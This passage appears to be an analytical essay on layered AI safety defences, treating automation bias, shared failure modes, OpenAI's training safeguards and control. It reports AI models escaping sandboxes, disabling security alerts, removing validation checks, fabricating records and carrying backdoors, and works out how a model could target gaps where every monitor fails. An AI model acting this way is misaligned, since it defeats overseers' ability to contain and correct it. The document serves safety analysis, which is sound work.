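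People lose much of their independence when they see the AI's verdict first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, in which users overlook problems that a system failed to flag and act on its wrong advice. Research on aviation and monitoring tasks found this bias with older automation, and there is now evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), people may even abandon their own correct judgement. Under heavy workload, they monitor a system less carefully the more they trust it. A very reliable monitor may therefore have the least attentive reviewers when it fails.

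Suppose a monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions and a reviewer, judging alone, misses 20%. The effect of the reviewer depends on the arrangement:

- If the reviewer judges every action without seeing the monitor's verdict, and their failures are independent, both miss 2%.
- If the reviewer sees the verdict "safe" first and then misses 60% of the actions that the monitor missed, both miss 6%.
- If the reviewer sees only what the monitor flags, at least 10% get through, because nobody looks at the monitor's misses.

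The last arrangement is common because it saves the most work. It can reduce false alarms but provides no redundancy against missed dangers.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide before seeing it. Explanations are less dependable because they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the task alone. *Trusting the Tool* also tests whether a language model that looks for security flaws relies too much on a static-analysis program's reports, so the order of evidence may matter for AI reviewers too.

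A reviewer can also go wrong without deferring to the AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who combines her own evidence with the AI's as if the two were independent. If they overlap, she counts the shared part twice, and her expected loss is

1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

Here T is the combined precision of her prior knowledge, her own evidence and the AI's evidence, τ_A is the precision of the AI's evidence, and λ measures the overlap. If the three precisions are 1, 2 and 7, her loss is 0.1 + 0.14λ, while the AI alone has a loss of 0.125. Once λ exceeds about 0.18, the person and the AI together do worse than the AI alone. The result is theoretical, but the risk is real for a reviewer who reads the same incomplete log as the model and takes the model's agreement as confirmation.

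Errors can also pass from one generation of models to the next, because developers train new models on data that people produced with the help of older ones (*Bias in the Loop*, 2025). If reviewers accept a model's wrong labels, the next model learns them. The study also found that people's attitudes towards AI were a better predictor than demographic factors of how well they judged its suggestions, so a test with a few enthusiastic engineers may not show how well the eventual reviewers will do.

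The size of automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, so a team has to measure it with its own reviewers. The team could mix known dangerous actions into the reviewers' normal work and show the monitor's verdict for a random half of the cases. It could then compare how often reviewers miss the dangerous actions that the monitor also missed when they see the verdict and when they don't.

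### A decision procedure

The following procedure determines what a team can claim for a pair of redundant elements. It applies to one safety requirement at a time.

1. **Can each element satisfy the requirement when the other fails?** If not, the team cannot split the requirement and should go to step 4.
2. **Does the dependent failure analysis close every coupling factor?** If any remains open or has failed, go to step 4.
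3. **Can engineers verify at least one element against a complete specification, without relying on the other element's outputs?** If so, the team can claim independence for this requirement. If both elements are learned, the answer is normally no, and testing alone would take about as many inputs as proving the whole system safe.
4. **Has the team tested the current versions of both elements on the same dangerous inputs, drawn from the intended operating conditions?** If so, it can claim the measured improvement, but both elements keep the initial ASIL. If not, it can claim nothing for the redundancy.

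A team has to repeat the procedure whenever it retrains a component, changes a sensor or rewrites the requirement. Under this procedure, the team can credit the lidar monitor in the experiment by Terrosi and colleagues only with a measured improvement, because the monitor did not prevent every crash. The team can also credit a human reviewer who judges first with a measured improvement, but the reviewer has no specification that engineers could verify.

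Here is the result for three common pairs.

| Pair | Result | What the team can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Two fine-tunes of one model | Fails step 2 | Nothing without a joint test |
| Models from two vendors | Usually fails step 2 or 3 | A measured improvement, after a joint test |
| A model and a rule-based limiter | Can pass steps 1 to 3 | Independence, for the limiter's requirement only |

When two components are fine-tuned from the same base model, that model is a coupling factor that no amount of fine-tuning data removes. In the earlier planner and monitor example, a joint test showed that the monitor stopped 70% of the planner's dangerous paths. The carmaker can claim that figure for those two versions under those test conditions. Without the test, it would have had no basis for any claim. It might have done better to spend the money for the second fine-tune on licensing a different base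 model.

Two models from different vendors may have separate weights, sensors and labelling teams, and they are worth testing together because the improvement could be large. But vendors rarely disclose their pretraining data, and one may have trained its model on the other's outputs. Even with full disclosure, neither model has a complete specification to verify it against. The team should report how often both models fail on the same input, and compare the pair with the better model alone.

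**A model and a rule-based limiter.** Suppose a neural network drives a shuttle that must never exceed 20 km/h. A limiter on separate hardware reads its own wheel-speed sensor, and it cuts the motor and applies the brakes before the shuttle reaches that speed. The requirement fits in one sentence, and the limiter can enforce it whatever the network does, even after retraining. If the analysis also resolves the remaining coupling factors, such as the power supply and the brakes, the limiter and its sensor can take the full ASIL for this requirement, and the network can be rated QM. But the shuttle can still hit a pedestrian at 15 km/h, so the network keeps its original ASIL for the requirement to avoid pedestrians.

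## Judging layered defences against misaligned AI

The shuttle's limiter can take the full ASIL because its requirement fits in one sentence. Nobody has written a comparable specification for keeping a powerful language model from pursuing unintended aims, so developers rely on layered defences.

### Why developers use several layers

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, AI developers typically layer several complementary safeguards rather than rely on any single one. OpenAI, in *How we think about safety and alignment*, lists defence in depth among its core principles and writes that it stacks interventions "to create safety through redundancy". Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, find that Google DeepMind applies the same idea to misuse by customers. They link defence in depth to James Reason's Swiss cheese model of accidents, in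 which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens only where the holes in all the slices line up.

The argument for layered defences starts from the fact that no single safeguard is nearly reliable enough when a failure could be catastrophic. Dung and Mai quote the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which concluded that no method reliably prevented even overtly unsafe outputs.

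Dung and Mai illustrate the possible gain by comparing one technique that fails with probability 0.01 with ten that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 1 in 10 billion. If they always fail together, it is 0.1, which is ten times worse than the one good technique. If a single cause defeats all ten in 1% of cases, they are no better than the one good technique.

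OpenAI's more recent *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a more modest aim for the company's layers: when one fails, the others should help prevent harm, limit it or alert staff. The layers do not need to be fully independent to meet this aim, but they must rarely all fail together in the cases that matter.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai ask which alignment techniques would fail under the same conditions. They consider only techniques that shape the model itself, through training or design, and leave out monitoring, adversarial testing and governance. They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety, and examine seven:

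- Safety tax: making the system safe costs so much money or performance that developers don't do it.
- Capability: AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Deception: early in its training, a model starts pretending to share its developers' aims.
- Collusion: several AI systems cooperate to defeat the technique.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
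- Evaluation: judging an output is not much easier than producing it.
- Generalisation: a model carries its alignment training over to new situations in dangerous ways.

They then decide for each technique whether each condition could defeat it.

| Technique | How it is meant to work | Conditions that can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human-feedback training | People rate outputs, and the model learns to produce what they rate highly | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation |
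| AI-feedback training | Another model does the rating, following written principles | The same five, plus collusion |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which should end up better than its supervisor | The same five, plus collusion |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation (safety tax unclear) |
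| Representation engineering | Researchers find the internal signals for concepts such as honesty and alter them | Deception, generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A system explains observations and answers questions but pursues no goals | Safety tax (capability and collusion unclear) |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, and a new model learns from the combined result | Safety tax, generalisation |

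The three techniques that take few resources to use today share almost all their failure modes. AI-feedback training and weak-to-strong training have the same failure modes, and human-feedback training has all of them except collusion, because no other AI takes part in the rating. All three adjust a pretrained model according to judgements of its outputs. In a dependent failure analysis, they therefore share a base model and much of a training objective, so a developer who applies all three should not count them as three layers.

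Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment that supports this, in which Hubinger and colleagues planted a backdoor in a language model. The backdoor could remain even after a combination of human-feedback training, fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, and adversarial training, which exposes a model to inputs meant to provoke misbehaviour.

Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual failure modes to a more reliable one with common failure modes. For example, suppose a developer already has a technique that fails in 10% of cases. Adding a second technique that fails in 5% of cases, all of them among those 10%, lowers the joint failure rate to 5%. Adding an independent technique that fails in 20% of cases would instead lower it to 2%.

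### What the table cannot show

The entries in the table record only whether a condition can defeat a technique. Suppose one model in ten becomes deceptive early in training, and two techniques are both vulnerable to deception. If each fails on only 1% of deceptive models, independently of the other, both fail on 0.001% of all models. If each fails on every deceptive model, both fail on 10% of all models. The entries would be the same in both cases, although the risk differs by a factor of 10,000.

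Dung and Mai collected no data on joint failures and call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain. It resembles the list of coupling factors at the start of a dependent failure analysis, before anyone has tested a pair of elements.

The paper's text is also inconsistent with its table in places. The table lists deception and collusion as no threat to iterated amplification, but according to the text, the AIs working on different subtasks may be prone to both. The paper recommends iterated amplification partly because it has so few failure modes, but if the text is right, it has four and is no longer among the techniques with the fewest. The table marks the effect of capability on Scientist AI as unclear, while the text treats it as a failure mode, because even a chatbot without goals might manipulate people if it were intelligent enough.

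Unlike the other six conditions, the safety tax affects whether developers use a technique at all. If the tax is too high, they won't use it, and pairing it with a low-tax technique doesn't make up for this, because they would then be relying on the second technique alone.

### Debate plus representation engineering

Dung and Mai consider the combination of debate and representation engineering the most promising. Debate can expose a deceptive model because the opposing model gains by pointing out the lie. Representation engineering does not depend on anyone's ability to judge outputs, and it involves no second AI that might collude.

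Debate and representation engineering still share one failure mode, dangerous generalisation. A model trained through debate could learn to be honest only in situations like those it met in training. Representation engineering might teach a model to deceive more effectively rather than to be honest. In their discussion, Dung and Mai imply that representation engineering avoids this problem, which contradicts both their table and their analysis of the technique.

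Collusion defeats debate and deception defeats representation engineering, so two deceptive models that colluded might get past both defences. A deceptive model seems more likely than an honest one to collude, so this combination is more plausible than it appears from a table that lists the two conditions separately.

No experiment has yet tested the pair. Dung and Mai know of no highly capable general-purpose model trained by debate, and they leave open whether developers can fit debate into the usual training process. In their table, Scientist AI and representation engineering share no definite failure mode. But Dung and Mai expect a Scientist AI to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies have a strong incentive not to build one.

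### Three layers around a training run

All of these techniques try to make the model itself safe. A developer can also restrict what the model can do and monitor what it does. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, combines these approaches. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI wants such documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and does not claim to have one yet.

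The guidelines describe three technical layers. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news account, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explain what they consist of:

- Alignment training aims to stop the model from learning to misbehave. Developers repair tasks in which cheating earns a reward, penalise attempts to cheat, and track whether the model notices that it is being tested.
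- Containment keeps the model inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that developers repeatedly attack to find its gaps. They store records of the agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter later.
- Monitoring looks for known kinds of misaligned behaviour as they happen. A serious alert goes to a person on call, and the run pauses automatically if nobody responds in time.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express notes, and not the later use of the model by staff or customers.

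To split the requirement that a model in training must not harm anyone outside the company, OpenAI would have to show that each layer could satisfy it when the others fail. But OpenAI writes that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, and that the July attack on Hugging Face showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. Monitoring detects problems, but it prevents harm only if something also stops the model in time. The layers therefore fail the first step of the decision procedure for such a broad requirement, and a developer can claim at most a measured improvement. A narrower requirement might pass, depending on what each pair of layers has in common.

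#### Alignment training and monitoring

Alignment and monitoring share more causes of failure than any other pair of layers, starting with the list of known problems that both are built from. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff used a long-running model internally and saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had not covered. The company used what it learned to build new tests, improve the model's alignment and add monitoring. This was a sensible response, but both layers are still likely to miss a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet.

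Both layers also depend on the same idea of good behaviour, and they may depend on the same base model. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent among its monitors, and automated graders score models during training. An assessor should ask whether the grader, the reviewer and the model in training are related. If they are similar enough, work by Goel and colleagues suggests that each may overrate the others' answers.

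Alignment training can also damage monitoring. Monitors often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI notes that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat. If a grader penalised such sentences, the model might learn to omit them and still cheat. OpenAI's September guidelines therefore recommend hiding the chain of thought from automated graders, which removes the most direct way training could cause this failure.

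OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives an example of another path, in which a misunderstanding is enough to make an agent disable a safeguard, without any hidden aim. A user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. In the terms of ISO 26262, this is a cascading failure, because an error in the agent's behaviour switched off part of the layer meant to catch such errors.

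OpenAI also uses activation probes, which detect patterns in a model's internal activity. Because the probes don't depend on what the model writes, they share fewer causes of failure with the other monitors. But Dung and Mai expect that a model could trick representation engineering if it became deceptive early in training, and activation probes may share this weakness.

Engineers cannot claim that these two layers are independent, because both are largely learned and neither has a complete specification that engineers could verify. They can claim only the measured rate at which monitoring catches the current model's actual misbehaviour.

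#### Alignment training and containment

A sandbox has no training data or base model, so it cannot inherit errors from them. Testing can still connect the two layers, because OpenAI has teams of its strongest models attack the sandbox, and its guidelines recommend using checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from its frontier training runs.

The effect on independence depends on why the attackers miss a gap. If they are not capable enough to find it, the model in training will probably miss it too, at least until it becomes more capable, so the shared blind spot does little harm. But a misaligned checkpoint might find a gap and not report it. The same training flaw would then have produced both a model inclined to escape and a test report that omits the gap. Developers can reduce this risk by adding human attackers and conventional scanning tools, and by checking the sandbox's own records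 of what the attacking models did.

An alignment failure also changes the demands on the sandbox. A model that stays within its instructions rarely tests the sandbox's boundaries, so months without an escape are little evidence that it would contain a model that tries to leave. OpenAI's audits have found models that attempted to cross sandbox boundaries to recover lost data. The relevant failure rate is the one for models trying to defeat containment, which may be far higher than the rate in ordinary use.

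Despite these links, this pair is the best candidate for a claim of independence if the developer narrows the requirement to a simple rule, such as "No data may pass from the training computers to the internet". Engineers can enforce this rule by leaving out the physical connection, and they can inspect the result without trusting anything the model writes. Retraining the model would not change the physical separation.

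Barriers that depend on software settings are weaker. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how a model in training got limited internet access on 20 September 2026 by exploiting a gap in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. A claim based on such a barrier needs evidence that every setting is right and stays right after each change.

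Even complete physical separation would support a claim for that one requirement only. It would not stop a model from putting a hidden flaw into code that staff later copy out of the sandbox and use. The developer would still have to rely on alignment, monitoring and code review for that hazard.

#### Containment and monitoring

Developers build both layers on their own computers and from the same list of what a model can reach. A service missing from that list, like the one agents used to exchange messages before the Hugging Face attack, may be neither blocked nor watched. A model that obtained administrator rights might also both leave the sandbox and interfere with the logs its monitors read. The unalterable records in OpenAI's guidelines protect what the system has already stored, but they don't help if it stops recording.

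The September escape is evidence that containment and monitoring do not always fail together. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But if we treat this as one trial with no misses, it shows with 95% confidence only that monitoring misses fewer than 95% of containment failures. Even that bound is optimistic, because we might never have learned of an escape that monitoring missed.

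Engineers could support a stronger claim with a monitor that uses no learned components. A device outside the cluster could measure all traffic across the boundary and halt the run as soon as anything crossed it. With a separate sensor and power supply, it would resemble the speed limiter on the shuttle. OpenAI has built something similar to the halting part. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's "Control Room" can stop further outputs from research workloads within 35 seconds of a command, and that the control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each workload to shut itself down. Engineers could claim only a measured improvement from a learned monitor that judges whether the traffic looks suspicious.

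OpenAI also varies how much it relies on each layer. During training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. After release, it relies more on alignment and system-level controls. This resembles ASIL decomposition because confidence in some layers makes up for doubts about another. The approach therefore needs the same evidence that the cause of an alignment failure would not also defeat the layers meant to compensate for it.

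### When a model chooses its cases

ISO 26262 assumes that a component has no influence over when it meets the conditions that make it fail. A flaw in steering software, for instance, does not affect how often the car drives on a country road at high speed. A misaligned model might have such an influence, because it could behave well until it found a situation in which it expected every layer to fail.

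Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has sketched safety cases for more dangerous models. In these sketches, it assumes that developers cannot rule out that a model can deliberately perform badly on capability tests or undermine monitoring.

A joint failure rate is an average over the situations a system encounters, and Ghanem stresses that it holds only for a particular distribution of them. A model that chooses when to misbehave changes that distribution. If the model knows every weakness, the relevant measure is the chance that every layer fails in the situation where that chance is highest, rather than the average across situations.

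Suppose a model works on 1,000 tasks, each of which gives it an opportunity to cause the same harm. Each of three defensive layers fails on 100 of the tasks. If the failures are independent, any two layers fail together on 10 tasks, and all three fail on 1. The failure correlation φ is 0 for every pair, so the layers pass any test of average correlation.

Now let the model favour the tasks on which every layer fails. If there are g such tasks and the model is w times as likely to act on one of them as on any other task, the probability that a single harmful attempt succeeds is

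wg / (wg + 1,000 − g)

The table compares the independent layers with three layers that have a common weakness. These three all fail on 20 tasks, about the same share as in the earlier example of three safeguards.

| How strongly the model favours the gaps (w) | Success rate, independent layers (g = 1) | Success rate, layers with a common weakness (g = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no preference) | 0.1% | 2% |
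| 10 | 1% | 17% |
| 100 | 9% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 95% |
| The model acts only on the gaps | 100% | 100% |

With independent layers, a model with w = 1,000 succeeds 500 times as often as a test on randomly chosen tasks would predict, even though φ is 0. With the common weakness, even a weak preference for the gaps raises the success rate from 2% to 17%, although φ is only about 0.18 for each pair, which might look acceptable. Independence still helps against a model with incomplete information about the gaps, because it leaves fewer to find, but it gives no protection against a model that can locate a remaining gap.

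Systems with the same low φ and low average failure rates can therefore be very different. Suppose each layer instead has a 10% chance of failing on every task. The average joint failure rate is still 0.1% and φ is still 0, but the model now gains nothing by choosing between tasks, because no task is easier than another. This is the case of equal difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely for ordinary programs. Developers can move towards it by making part of the defence unpredictable, for example by having people inspect a random sample of an agent's work that the agent cannot identify in advance.

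A model could come to misbehave mainly where its defences have gaps, without planning to. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. If cheating is rewarded only when the grader misses it, training removes the cheating that the grader detects and strengthens the rest. A monitor with the same weaknesses as the grader will then miss much of what remains. Terrosi and colleagues found a similar effect in their simulated cars, where most of the crashes that training removed were ones the safety monitor could have prevented.

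Evidence that current models choose when to misbehave is mixed. OpenAI's audits have caught models removing validation checks that blocked them and fabricating lost records without telling the user. These cases involve concealment, but they don't show that a model was searching for gaps in several safeguards at once. In another OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, because a model that hid its aims during tests would do the opposite. The result is reassuring about those models and those warnings. However, more capable models will be better at recognising tests, and OpenAI cautions that evidence about one generation may not be enough for the next.

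If a model might choose when to misbehave, developers have to search for joint failures instead of waiting for them to appear in a random sample. OpenAI gives "auditor agents" a large amount of computing power to explore how a model might misbehave. The agents change the task, observe the response and adapt their next attempt. When they succeed, OpenAI can check whether its other safeguards would have detected and contained the behaviour. This is the right kind of joint test, but it indicates how much effort it takes to find a gap rather than how rare gaps are, so the result applies only to models that search no better than the auditors did.

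The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, proposes that developers count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model abandons it for strategic reasons. Developers also need records of these attempts to work out how often each layer fails when another has failed. If the sandbox blocks an attempt, alignment has failed but containment has worked, and a log of completed escapes alone would omit the attempt.

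### The value of imperfect layers

Supporters of layered defences can reply that partly dependent layers still stop some failures. In the earlier example, three safeguards with a common weakness failed together about a fifth as often as one safeguard failed alone.

Layers can also limit harm they fail to prevent, which a calculation based only on success and failure leaves out. Business Today reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack through its expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI expanded the system after the attack, so the replay is not an independent test, but a warning that early would have left plenty of time to stop the agents. This benefit depends on the harm being slow. A misaligned model that chose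 when to cause harm might prefer an action that takes effect within minutes, such as sending out stolen data.

As with the voting programs, these benefits justify adding layers but not weakening one layer because the others exist.

A second reply is that layers of different kinds have less in common than Dung and Mai's results suggest. Their strongest finding concerns three training techniques that a developer would apply to the same model, all of which belong to one of OpenAI's three layers. They left out monitoring and governance, which they regard as promising parts of a layered defence because they differ so much from the techniques in the table. Disconnecting a network cable, for example, works the same way whether or not a model is deceptive.

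This reply is largely right about technical causes, but human causes remain. As Dung and Mai note, every safety technique depends on fallible people and equipment. The same company decides which hazards to consider, sets the deadline and pays for all three layers. OpenAI's guidelines try to counter this by having another team member write a dissenting report on flaws in each safety case. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Such reviews may catch an error that affects every layer, although people in one company may also share assumptions about what a model can do. thezvi worries about any approach that relies on listing risks, and doubts that following all the guidelines would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. A risk that nobody listed could be a common cause of failure in all the layers.

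If a developer can show that a model is not capable of causing a particular harm, the safety case does not need redundant layers against that harm. Anthropic's sketches concern models for which developers can no longer show this.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) rests on training instead. It requires a developer to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the system close to a global equilibrium of the debate game, a state in which neither debater could gain by changing its strategy.
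2. In such a state, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a set limit during deployment, because training continues.
4. The system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes at that error rate.

The argument also assumes that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough. None of the claims relies on multiplying the failure rates of separate layers, so correlation between layers cannot invalidate the argument. Each claim is hard to establish, however, and the fourth is weakened if the system can choose where it makes mistakes. If a system makes a million decisions with an error rate of at most 0.1%, it may make up to 1,000 mistakes. These might be harmless if they were spread at random over routine work, but if one of them can hand over the password to the company's servers, the low error rate alone does not make the system safe. The developer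 would have to show that no set of 1,000 mistakes could lead to an unacceptable outcome, wherever the system made them.
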